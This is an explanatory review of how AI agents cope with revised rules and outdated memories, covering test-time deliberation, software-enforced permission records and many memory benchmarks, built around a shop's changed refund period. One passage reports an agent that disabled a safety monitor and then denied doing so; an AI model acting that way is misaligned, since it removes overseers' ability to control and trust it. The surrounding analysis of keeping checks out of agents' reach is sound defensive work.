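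The alternative is to keep the rules in the prompt and have the model reason over them before each answer, which researchers call test-time deliberation. A revision then takes effect on the next call. In the shop's case, the model would read the current refund policy, draft a reply, compare the draft with the policy and correct it before sending. The shop pays for the extra text and reasoning for every answer, even when no rule is in doubt.

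Test-time deliberation suits an operator's rules better than a developer's root rules. A shop can't retrain a commercial model every time it changes its refund period, and it already has a developer message where it can put the policy. But a model that obeys OpenAI's version clause should disregard a later edition of the Spec placed in its prompt. To deliver root rules at test time, OpenAI would have to train the model to follow whatever rules arrive through a particular channel instead of a particular text, and anyone who controlled that channel could change the rules.

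Loading the text also solves only part of the problem. It prevents omission but not non-use.

### Leaving the last decision to ordinary software

Software outside the model can enforce some rules regardless of what the model has read or remembered. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec sketches how this could work for an agent's permissions. It recommends recording what the user has agreed to in a semi-structured form that the platform can validate and enforce, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and constraints on particular tools, plus a free-text field for everything else. Every record needs a time limit, after which the agent has to stop until somebody confirms a new one. Any agent given delegated work must follow the same record and any later changes to it.

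The time limit is a useful defence against stale permission. An agent that still remembers being allowed to spend money last month can't act on that memory, because the permission has expired and the program enforces the limit.

OpenAI's example of a business trip to London shows what such a record can and can't hold. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for finishing the reservations, and asks the user to confirm both. A program can check these limits by adding up the payments and reading a clock. The user has also asked for a hotel near Canary Wharf, and the assistant assumes a preference for non-stop flights. A program could check these too if somebody defined "near" and decided what should happen when no non-stop flight exists. Most policies contain many phrases like these, and each one needs a definition or a person's judgement.

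Checks of this kind stop forbidden actions, so they can't catch an agent that follows an outdated restriction and takes no action. When the shop's agent refuses the customer on day 45, it never calls the payment system, which stores the correct 60-day limit. The check would work well if the shop had shortened its refund period, because the agent would then try to issue refunds that are no longer allowed. When a rule becomes more generous, the shop has to route refusals through the software too, for instance by having the agent submit the order number and the program return the decision.

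The software also holds another copy of the rule. If an employee updates the policy page but not the payment system, the agent will promise a refund that the system blocks. A shop can avoid this by having the page and the system read the refund period from a single setting.

Finally, the check has to run somewhere the agent can't edit. Constantin notes that a week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and then denied it. Denying the agent's account permission to change the check is stronger protection than instructing the agent not to tamper with it.

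### Rules that don't fit, and rules that drop out

The most common practical objection is length. A company may have hundreds of pages of policy, and text that the harness loads on every call takes up space and costs money each time. The airline in Context2Agent Bench had a limit of 12,000 tokens per call. If rules averaged 40 tokens, 100 of them would use a third of that limit.

The usual reply is to load only the most important rules and search for the rest. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which rules those are, and a rule that looked minor can turn out to govern an expensive case. A better way to save space in the context is to attach rules to actions. When the agent opens the refund tool, the harness adds the current refund policy to the context without a search. The shop needs a list of which policies go with which tools, but that list is much shorter than the policies.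 Attaching rules to tools won't help with rules about what the agent may say, since the agent doesn't need a tool to talk to a customer.

Long sessions are a second difficulty. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI shortens it in a way that favours "the newest and most relevant information", and the user may not know what the model can still see. A standing instruction from the start of the conversation then depends on a judgement of relevance again, which keeping rules out of retrieval was meant to avoid. A coding agent can lose an instruction file it loaded at the start in the same way if the harness treats the file as ordinary history.

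Operators can fix this by keeping the rules outside the part of the context that gets shortened and sending them again on every call. If the harness also reads them from the source of record each time, a revision reaches sessions already under way, though the old wording may remain earlier in the conversation. Rules trained into the model don't need to be sent again, but long sessions can affect them too. GovAI mentions extremely long periods of use as a pattern that can weaken a model's safeguards and that tests can miss.

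Gaps in formal rules are the hardest of these problems to solve with engineering. A program that meets a case outside its rules can block the action, allow it or pass it to a person. For a refund on software that may be faulty, passing it to a person is clearly right. If the person's decision is meant to apply again, the shop should add it to the official policy, because storing it only in the agent's memory creates another rule that nobody will think to revise.

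## Whether a model shown old and new guidance follows the new

If a model that sees the 30-day and 60-day refund rules together always applies the newer 60-day rule, the shop can leave its old pages in the retrieval store at little risk. Otherwise, something outside the model has to keep the old pages out of its view. The model's choice also matters when an agent checks a note before using it, because the agent then sees both the old note and the current page. It matters for fixed channels too, because an agent that receives its rules on every call may still have last week's wording earlier in the conversation.

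Most of the experiments on this use facts, such as who holds an office. Only a few involve rules.

### One old statement beside the new one

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured the harm from showing a model an obsolete statement alongside the latest one. They used the benchmark of numbered, invented facts on which Reddy and Challaram tested their method, and took the 74 questions whose answer had changed once. The prompt explained that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones. The model first received the latest statement and three about unrelated matters. The researchers then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete one and asked again. The swap turned 50 right answers into wrong ones, and in all 50 cases the model gave the obsolete value.

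*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison with real facts, using questions about facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. It tested three open models on 10,000 questions and GPT-4o on 1,000. Every passage carried the date of its last modification, and the prompt gave the current date and asked for the most up-to-date answer. In one condition, the model received one current passage and two irrelevant ones. Another condition differed only in that an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones. The table gives the share of correct answers in both experiments.

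| Model and material | Current version with unrelated text | One unrelated item replaced by the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, numbered facts | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, numbered facts | 100% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wikipedia | 77.2% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia | 89.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Wikipedia | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 92.8% | 78.4% |

All the models show some loss, even when dates or serial numbers are shown, though the loss is smaller in larger models. These models are now old, so the size of their loss is weak evidence of how much current models lose.

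Qwen2.5-7B lost 55 points on the numbered facts and only 23 on Wikipedia. Its training probably explains part of the difference. In the numbered list, the latest statement often contradicts common knowledge, for example by making Steve Jobs the chief executive of Microsoft in place of Satya Nadella, so the obsolete statement agrees with what the model learned in training. The model had little prior knowledge to use on the Wikipedia questions, and declined to answer 97% of them when given no passages. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of an old statement from the effect of ordinary knowledge. Wild and colleagues' cheap model, which handled plain corrections without error, was reading about invented entities, so it had no prior knowledge to favor the old statement.

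No model has learned this shop's refund period in training, but 30 days is a common period, so a model may tend to follow the withdrawn rule. If a shop moved from an unusual rule to a common one, the same tendency would favour the new rule.

The order of the passages also affects accuracy, and the best order depends on the model. With three passages, one of them outdated, Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.4% of the Wikipedia questions correctly when the newest passage came first and 73.5% when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the newest last, answering 63.9% correctly compared with 41.4% when it came first. GPT-4o also did better with the newest last, but only slightly, at 80.3% compared with 78.8%. When GPT-4o received only the current passage and the outdated one, the gap widened to 81.1% compared with 74.7%. An operator who switches models will have to test the order again.

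Retrieving more text can make it harder for a model to choose the new statement over the old one. Poikarayil and colleagues varied how much their search passed on, from about 4 statements to about 34. The latest statement was always included, yet Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% over all 100 questions, and from 26% to 12% on those with an older version. The old statement was already present at the smallest setting, so the extra text made an existing conflict harder to resolve. Accuracy also fell with a longer list of facts, from 69% to 58%. Widening the search is one way to avoid missing the current version, and in Murshed's test it nearly always brought that version in, but it may still lower the share of right answers.

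### When only the old version turns up

Sometimes the search misses the new text, and the model has only the old document and what it learned in training. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether that training protects the model from the outdated document. They collected 317 reversals from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. A typical legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop deferring to federal agencies on unclear statutes.

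Their measure leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong anyway:

$$P=\frac{\text{questions right without the document and wrong with it}}{\text{questions right without the document}}$$

The next table gives *P* for two small models under two prompts. The neutral prompt only shows the outdated text with its year. The stronger prompt labels the text "most current" and tells the model to follow it over prior knowledge.

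| Subject | Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow | Llama 3.1 8B, neutral | Llama 3.1 8B, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36% | 76% | 30% | 66% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

A model that gives the old answer under the stronger prompt is arguably following its instructions, so the neutral columns are the fairer test of its judgement. But the stronger prompt is realistic, since an operator who wants a support agent to quote company documents rather than its own recollection might write something very similar.

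Larger models are not clearly better at keeping a correct answer when shown an outdated document. Under the stronger prompt, Llama 3.1 70B abandoned 58 of 64 correct medical answers, a higher share than the smaller Llama model. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers and 12 of 46 legal ones. When given an up-to-date document instead, the six open models that Ahmed and colleagues tested each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions, which suggests that they relied on the document whether or not it was current.

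Outdated passages probably mislead models more often about company policies than about facts learned in training, because the models' weights don't contain the correct policy. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the three open models an outdated passage and an irrelevant one, the models answered 71% to 83% of questions wrong. With no passages, they answered 2% to 29% wrong and mostly said they were unsure.

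The medical result is also relevant to rules that a developer has trained into a model. A model that learned the current edition of its specification and then finds an old copy is roughly like GPT-5.5 reading an outdated guideline. The comparison is loose because developers train models to treat retrieved text as data rather than orders, and because Ahmed and colleagues asked for medical recommendations and did not test the model's own conduct. It still suggests that learning the right rule does little to protect a model unless it has also learned to ignore other copies.

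### A date is less useful than an end date

Ahmed and colleagues then kept the document fixed and changed only the date of the question. For 50 reversals with a known changeover, the model read the same old text twice, once with a question date before the change and once with a date after it. It chose between the old answer and the new one. The score is

$$G=R_{\text{valid}}-R_{\text{superseded}}$$

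where *R* is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer. A model that always follows the document scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that follows it only while it applies scores 1 − 0 = 1.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
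| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the "dates only" column may reflect missing information rather than poor reasoning about time. Suppose a page dated March 2024 gives a 30-day refund period. A reader can't tell from that date whether the shop changed the rule in 2025. The model would have to know about the change already, which it can't if the policy is private. Once the prompt included the date the guidance stopped applying, the task only required comparing two dates, which both large models did almost perfectly.

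This supports storing validity intervals, and also marking any old passage the agent must see with the date it stopped applying. "Withdrawn on 1 June" is enough for a large model, while "written in March" isn't. The small models mostly failed even when given the end date, so an operator running one should have a program compare the dates and withhold the old text. This works only if the dates are correct. When Ahmed and colleagues had a program re-rank documents partly by recency, poisoning fell by 4.6 to 10.0 points with accurate dates, but with incorrect dates the program never put the current document first.

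A model can also recognise an outdated text and follow it anyway. Asked only to judge the status of each medical document, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones. When a different prompt told it to follow the document, it gave a wrong or unclear answer to 35 of the 53 questions it could otherwise answer. That prompt didn't include the model's own verdict, so a system that asked for the verdict first and added it to the prompt might do better.

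### Whole histories and searched fragments

Models do much better when they can read the full history. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used 78 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations in which a user mentions a fact and later changes it. gpt-5.4 answered 92% correctly when given the relevant conversations in full. The frontier models tested scored 100% on artificial conversations with explicit updates, such as "I moved again; I'm in Atlanta now".

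In the other condition, the agent read one session at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each, and answered from the note alone.

| Model | Full conversations | Notes of 300 characters |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| gpt-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| gpt-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

Patel attributes the gap to poor maintenance of memory when facts change. This is partly right, but the errors he describes often involve missing facts. For example, when asked where a friend named Rachel had moved, gpt-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. The study also has no matching questions about facts that never changed, so some of the gap may come from the information lost whenever a conversation is squeezed into 300 characters. The study is better evidence that facts are omitted than that models prefer old values.

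On 25 of the questions, Patel lengthened the history from about 2 sessions to about 48, and gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Allowing a note 24 times longer left accuracy at 28%. Training a small open model with rewards for giving the current value helped a little, raising its correct answers from 7 to 13 out of 78 in a single run.

Commercial and open-source memory systems lose facts too, and they often fail to use the ones they retrieve. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on simulated conversations with 12 users, averaging 52 sessions each. When a user's circumstances had changed, for example with a new home or job, the systems gave the current answer 12% to 50% of the time. The best, LangMem, had the right memory among its top three results for 78% of these questions but answered only 50% correctly.

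Tao and colleagues also tested whether the systems detected that something had changed. The best system identified both the update and the order of the two values in 38% of cases, and the worst in 11%. When a later statement was simply false, such as a wrong birthplace, no system detected the contradiction more than 25% of the time. Systems sometimes gave correct answers without detecting the conflict. Memobase detected only 7% of these contradictions but gave the true value 42% of the time. An operator therefore can't rely on a memory system to flag conflicting entries, even if its answers look reasonable.

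The format of the recorded history makes some difference. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when the memory described past changes in ordinary prose, and 72 when it listed each version as a separate entry with its dates. The study attributes the drop to old values becoming visible to the model again. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to assume that a more elaborate record is easier for a model to read.

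### Acting on the new value

In *When Does Memory Help?*, the agent had to use remembered values in tool calls, for instance to refund an agreed amount. It succeeded in 30 of the 55 episodes where it had retrieved the latest value. The same model, gpt-4.1-mini, completed 95% to 100% of these tasks when it received all the earlier sessions in order, so it could act on a changed value. With retrieval, it had no way to tell which value was the latest, because the search returned old and new values together without any sign of their age.

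(The count of 30 is probably slightly low. A person who checked 100 episodes disagreed with the scoring program on seven, and each time the program had missed a value that the agent did use.)

Later runs added GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For tasks with a changed value, the table shows the range of success rates across the three models and three kinds of work.

| What the agent received | Success rate |
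|---|---|
| All earlier sessions, in order | 100% |
| A summary that a model rewrote after each session | 80–100% |
| A store of facts that overwrites old values | 70–100% |
| Passages found by embedding search | 30–95% |

Performance with search was also the least predictable. On the same customer-support tasks, gpt-4.1-mini succeeded 45%, 90% and 75% of the time in three runs that differed only in their random seed. A company that tested such an agent only once could easily misjudge it. In the pilot, adding search to the fact store gave worse results than the fact store alone in all three kinds of work, because the search brought back values that the store had already overwritten. A shop that rewrites its policy notes but leaves the old documents searchable would make the same mistake.

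The summaries did far better here than Patel's 300-character notes, probably because each series had only four to six short sessions and a few facts to carry forward. Neither result shows what would happen with hundreds of policies.

The pattern held for a newer model. On the customer-support tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75% of the time with search and 100% with either a summary or the fact store. Its search result was close to GPT-4.1's 70% and below the older Claude Haiku 4.5's 90%. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, succeeding only 75% of the time with the full history. It quoted the updated refund amount correctly but declined to pay it, because the only evidence for the change was a customer's word in an earlier chat. The refusal counts as a failure on a test that scores completed tasks, but a shop might well prefer it.

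### What carries over to rules

Among these experiments, only the legal and platform-policy questions of Ahmed and colleagues concern rules, and they test whether a model can state a rule, not whether an agent obeys it. Context2Agent Bench comes closer to testing obedience, because its support agents had to apply changing policies. The agents did well with a single old figure but worse as outdated versions accumulated. The benchmark's contradictory pages carried visible dates or labels. Most of the factual tests pair the current value with only one old value, so they may understate the problem in a store nobody has pruned for years.

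Models should have the same basic weakness with rules as with facts, because two conflicting fragments with no sign of which is newer are as hard to sort when they state a refund period as when they state an address. But agents must also apply a rule to a case, and they get that wrong even when no old version exists. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested three frontier agents on airline bookings with only the current policy in view. They sometimes granted requests that the policy forbade and sometimes failed to make changes it allowed. When a second copy of the same model checked each action against the policy and the conversation, the share of tasks that the agents got right in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. A test of whether agents follow a changed rule therefore needs a comparison group that never saw the old rule, to distinguish ordinary mistakes from those caused by the old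 rule.

An agent's past decisions can also mislead it even when the rule is clear. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), a model guarding a queue correctly released one item and then became more likely to release a similar one that its rule restricted. Writing each item's status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87% of this effect in every model tested and worked better than repeating the rule. No rule had changed in that experiment, but a log of refusals from before 1 June could mislead the shop's agent in the same way. If so, adding a line such as "bought 20 June, refundable until 19 August" to the order record would help more than repeating the policy.

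Factual tests could mislead an operator most when rules have conditions. Tao and colleagues tested preferences that depend on circumstances, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening, by asking when each one applied. LangMem, the best system at keeping up with changed facts, got only 16% of these right, while MemOS got 84%. A refund policy with one period for purchases before 1 June and another for later ones has the same structure, and a memory system that is good at replacing old values may wrongly discard the first period. An operator choosing a memory system for policies should test it on conditional rules as well as changed ones.

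## Whether replacing the source document is enough

Editing the shop's policy page doesn't correct what the agent has already derived from it, such as a summary of a day's cases, a plan for next week, a lesson about difficult customers, or a guess at what the manager prefers.

Existing memory systems do little about items derived from a source that has since changed. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) took records of agents at work, then deleted or corrected some of the source items or changed a tool's interface. Six memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected summaries, cached results, skills and other items available for use. These items came from tool calls and past tasks, not company policies, but nothing about a policy would make its copies easier to find.

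Searching for the old wording is unreliable too. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 35 secrets, such as a door code, in conversations that a small model turned into memories. The memories contained the exact secret in 14 cases and its topic in 22, so in at least eight cases a search for the exact secret would have missed a memory about it. Letting old memories fade is no better. Ding and colleagues point out that a memory with a lower weight is still in the store, and the right query can still retrieve it.

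### One lowered limit and the notes that relied on it

Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent place orders of up to $10,000 without a manager's approval, then lowers the limit to $5,000. The agent's memory contains three items from before the change.

| Stored item | How it relied on the old limit | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| A workflow: "place orders up to $10,000 directly, send larger ones to a manager" | It repeats the figure | Revise it, because the new limit settles the new wording |
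| A shortlist of three vendors whose usual orders need no approval | The agent compared each vendor's usual order with the limit | Keep it, because the usual orders are $3,200, $4,100 and $4,800 |
| A note that Priya may approve orders while the finance director is away | The director agreed to this when only orders above $10,000 needed approval | Mark it uncertain and ask the director, because Priya would now be approving smaller orders too |

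In a dependency graph, an arrow runs from the limit to each of these items, and more arrows can run from the items to whatever depends on them. If the agent used the workflow to schedule a $7,000 order for Friday, that order also depends on the limit, and a manager now has to approve it.

A program can find all four items by following the arrows, if somebody recorded them, but it can't treat all four the same way. Deleting everything that depended on the limit would throw away a good shortlist. Replacing "$10,000" with "$5,000" throughout the store would fix the workflow but do nothing about Priya.

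### Changes that don't mention the old memory

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that several later papers reuse, does not record which pieces of information depend on which others. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an early remark by a user and a later remark that makes the first out of date without mentioning it. Both are placed among unrelated conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens. The scenarios concern facts about users' lives, not rules.

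In half of the scenarios, both remarks are about the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. Chao and colleagues call this a co-referential conflict. In the other half, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. This is a propagated conflict, and the approval limit affects the delegation note in the same way.

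Each scenario has three questions, making 1,200 in all. For the cyclist, the first is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second requests a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day, which assumes the old state still holds. The third is an ordinary request for a commute plan, which the model can answer well only if it takes the injury into account. The table gives the share of correct answers, with co-referential conflicts before the slash and propagated ones after it.

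| System | Asked directly | Old state taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem, a memory system | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
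| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing models, at 55.2%. It usually recognised a change when asked about it directly, but mostly went along with questions that assumed the old state. This is worrying for a company, because an employee might well write "this order is under $10,000, so just place it".

LightMem often found the new remark and still failed. When it stored a new remark, the three existing entries closest to that remark included the old version 60.5% of the time, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. Both versions therefore stayed in memory, with neither given priority.

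CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes that decision when it writes a memory. It extracts possible changes from each new conversation, then looks for old memories about the same matter and other matters the change might affect. A model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current state unknown. When answering a question, the agent can rely only on active memories, and an unknown entry stops it from falling back on the old value. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

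Most of the gain came from direct questions and questions that assumed the old state still held. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it ran on a much weaker model. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), which tested CUPMem on medical conversations, describes it as a prototype for STALE's setting rather than a general memory design.

Newer systems have scored above 55.2%. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the propagated conflicts so that one agent leaves a team and returns after its four teammates have changed the shared state. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% with the best of the simpler methods and 88.8% with TRACE, which checks each of the returning agent's memories against what changed while it was away. These scores are hard to compare with the original ones because the set-up is different.

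In a smaller test on a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used four times as many tokens. On another benchmark, where updates specify what they replace, TRACE did not consistently improve results. The extra processing seems to help mainly when an update doesn't specify which memories it affects.

### Working out what a change implies

Most memory tests, including Patel's Supersede, change a fact and then test the agent on that same fact. *MEME* (2026), by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, tests the agent on something that depended on the changed fact. In Cascade questions, the user has already said how the dependent fact should change. For example, the user says that a diagnosis of high blood pressure would mean switching to a particular medicine, and later reports the diagnosis. The agent should then name the new medicine. In Absence questions, nobody has said what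 the new value would be, so the right answer is that the value is uncertain. The purchasing workflow resembles a Cascade question, and Priya's note resembles an Absence question.

The benchmark has 100 simulated histories of about 35,000 tokens each. A system gets credit only if it also answered correctly before the change, which rules out lucky answers from systems that never stored the fact. Across six memory systems running on gpt-4.1-mini, accuracy averaged 3% on Cascade and 2% on Absence. When a user asked the systems to forget a single fact, they passed only 17% of those questions.

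Better search alone wouldn't fix this. gpt-4.1-mini scored 3% on both tasks even when it read the entire history, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5% and 34%. Long-context models are good at reporting a fact's latest value, as Patel found, but working out its consequences is evidently a separate skill. A prompt that told the model to find the dependency and check whether its source had changed raised one embedding-based system to 34% and 42%. But the prompt gave the model the method that the test was meant to measure, and it made answers to simpler questions worse.

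The best result came from giving Claude Opus 4.7 a single text file to maintain. When it recorded a fact that depended on another, it added a line naming the other fact. When that other fact changed, it looked for such lines and wrote the new value straight into the file. This raised accuracy to 32% on Cascade and 60% on Absence in a test of 20 histories. It cost $1.52 per history, about 23 times the baseline, though Jung and colleagues put it at about 70 times in an earlier abstract. A company that changes its approval limits a few times a year could easily afford $1.52 per history.

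The same design did worse on other abilities than having gpt-4.1-mini maintain the file. Exact recall fell from 95% to 60%, and the ability to list a fact's past values fell from 70% to 20%.

### Keeping a map of dependencies

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested what a program can do when the arrows are already there. PACMI stores memories as a graph, with one kind of link for a memory that supports another and a second kind for a memory that a later decision used. When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which memories it directly replaces. A program then follows the links and gives every memory one of four states:

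- Active memories can support current decisions.
- Memories that need verification rested on something that has changed.
- Historical-only memories mainly serve questions about the past.
- Superseded memories contain a value that new evidence has replaced.

In the purchasing example, the old limit would become superseded and the workflow would need verification. Friday's order would become historical-only because the agent used the workflow to make it. The program never deletes a memory's text.

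PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, and the strongest alternative answered 90%. Following the links contributed little to this lead. Errors rose from 3 to 11 without that step, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Most of the lead came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact, and accuracy fell to 83% without it.

The test was too small to show whether following links matters. Each case had only six old memories, and the agent saw up to five entries at once, so it nearly always saw the new evidence. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links by hand and included no dependent memory that, like the vendor shortlist, should stay valid, so the test couldn't show whether PACMI invalidates too many memories.

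Missing links in the record of what depends on what are a serious problem. Zhao and colleagues propose a system that withdraws everything that depended on a changed source, rebuilds what it can, and returns only items that pass validation. By design, it leaves no stale item in use if the record is complete. When the researchers removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, presumably because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain.

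### Auditing the answer instead of the memory

A derived copy may be easier to catch by its effect on an answer than to find in the store. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, check the agent's draft before the user sees it. Extracting the draft's claims and comparing each with memory can miss an outdated assumption, because the assumption often goes unstated. For example, a list of weekend ideas for someone who has left Seattle can be full of Seattle venues without claiming that the person lives there. On ordinary requests, a GPT-5.5 auditor working from the draft's claims found the stale assumption only 38% of the time.

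The StateAuditor system therefore also lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits each current value. To order a repair based on a change, it needs one quotation for the old state and one for the new, each from a single memory entry, and a program must confirm that the new entry is later. The program can't tell whether the new entry really replaces the old one.

On all 400 STALE scenarios, retrieval alone scored 39.5%, an earlier version of the auditor scored 68.6%, and the current version scored 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the search for changes, scored 69.2%, so the current version's gain over the earlier one doesn't come just from extra computation. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the auditor produced no reliable gain.

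In the refund case, this approach doesn't require anyone to find the lesson "be firm with late refund requests". An auditor that starts from "the refund period rose to 60 days on 1 June" could reject a refusal on day 45, whatever prompted it. Nobody has tested this, because STALE contains no company policies.

The auditor can also change answers that were fine. In cases without any conflict, the current version rewrote 80% of answers, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A more cautious setting that only repairs outdated answers rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3%. That setting is the better choice for most support agents.

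### Why remembering can be worse than forgetting

An outdated memory of a rule can be worse than none, because the agent may act on it with confidence instead of looking the rule up, asking or guessing. *TEPA* measures the difference with a stream of tasks in which the tool that works suddenly changes. During this reversal, an agent that kept every memory active succeeded 21.0% of the time, one with no memory 30.9%, and one that revoked contradicted memories 95.0%.

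Overwriting old memories with the latest success also scored 21.0%. That policy stores a new tool only after it has worked, but an agent that keeps following the old memory rarely tries another tool. An agent that learns only from its successes may therefore never discover that a rule has changed.

The study gives a condition for when memory does net harm. If search returns a stale memory with probability ξ, the agent follows it with probability η, and its still-valid memories raise its success rate by *b*, memory is worse than none when

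$$\xi\eta>b$$

If half of an agent's searches return a stale memory and the agent follows it 60% of the time, stale memories cause errors in 30% of cases. The agent would then do better with no memory unless its other memories raised its success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Just after a reversal, that increase is small because most of what the agent remembers about the task is wrong.

In a test on changed preferences, the agent with append-only memory scored 13.8% during the reversal, while the agent without memory scored 83.7%. Over the whole test, even the best revocable memory did no better than no memory. The agents in these experiments were fixed programs, so the results show how memory rules behave but not how readily a language model follows an old memory.

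Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, found the same kind of harm in small real models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters). The prompt always contained the correct current value, and without any memory the models answered at least 98% of questions correctly. The 8-billion-parameter model ignored a plainly outdated note, but followed it in 94% to 100% of cases when the researchers made it look newer and more credible.

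Derived copies can look newer than their content is. If an agent writes a summary in April and turns it into a profile entry in July, the entry carries a later date than the June revision that made it wrong. A system that ranks recent text higher will then put the stale entry above the revision. To avoid this, each derived copy should carry both the date of the rule it came from and the date the agent wrote it.

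### The cost of invalidating too much

The safest-looking response to a changed rule is to discard everything it might have influenced. Ameur and colleagues built a system that does this when a user asks an agent to forget something. It records a link from every new memory to everything the model had in view when writing it, so it misses nothing inside the system. If users withdraw a random share *p* of the turns in their conversations, a memory written from *f* turns survives with a probability of about

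$$(1-p)^f$$

If each turn has a 1% chance of being withdrawn, a memory based on four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 130 turns has a 27% chance. The measured losses were similar. Withdrawing 1% of turns erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four turns at a time. Answers were also better with the four-turn windows. Operators can therefore limit the damage from a revision by having agents write many narrow notes instead of a few broad summaries.

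Overall accuracy can hide the loss of valid memories. In another test by Xiong and colleagues, an agent that returned with an empty memory answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly, even though none of the valid memories were still available to it. TRACE kept 93% to 98% of valid information available and rejected at least 98% of invalid information. The opposite error, keeping stale memories, is just as easy to miss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a task can succeed while a deleted fact still shapes the answer. A test of a policy change should therefore have separate counts for completed tasks, valid memories lost and stale memories kept.

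The PACMI experiment also measured how much history is lost when memories are overwritten. A method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI got all of them right.

Marking a memory as uncertain avoids both kinds of loss only if someone eventually resolves the uncertainty. If a company marks hundreds of notes after every revision and nobody reviews them, its agent will either constantly ask about them or learn to ignore the marks.

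### Consequences for the four views

Rewriting the store works only if it covers the agent's notes as well as the company's documents. In MEME, the memory system built on Karpathy's wiki design scored 1% on Cascade and 3% on Absence. In one case the researchers traced, the system's daily log contained the change, but the agent answered from a compiled article that still had the old value. Rebuilding every note from current documents would avoid this for everything except the agent's own lessons, which the operator has to review or drop.

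Dated versions make it easy to record when the 30-day rule stopped applying, but the April lesson has no validity dates. For this approach to cover it, the system would need to record which version of the rule each derived copy came from. An ordinary program could then flag the copy as soon as that version expired, without deleting anything. Recording these links is feasible, since Ameur and colleagues added automatic recording to an existing memory system in about 140 lines of code. It is still unclear how precisely a system can record them without also linking a note to everything else in the agent's context.

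Checking a memory before use fails if the agent checks the wrong source. Priya's note cites the finance director's message, which hasn't changed. The agent has to check the approval limit, and it will do so only if the note records that the delegation depended on that limit. Auditing the finished answer is a useful second check because the audit starts from the changed rule and doesn't rely on the note's citations.

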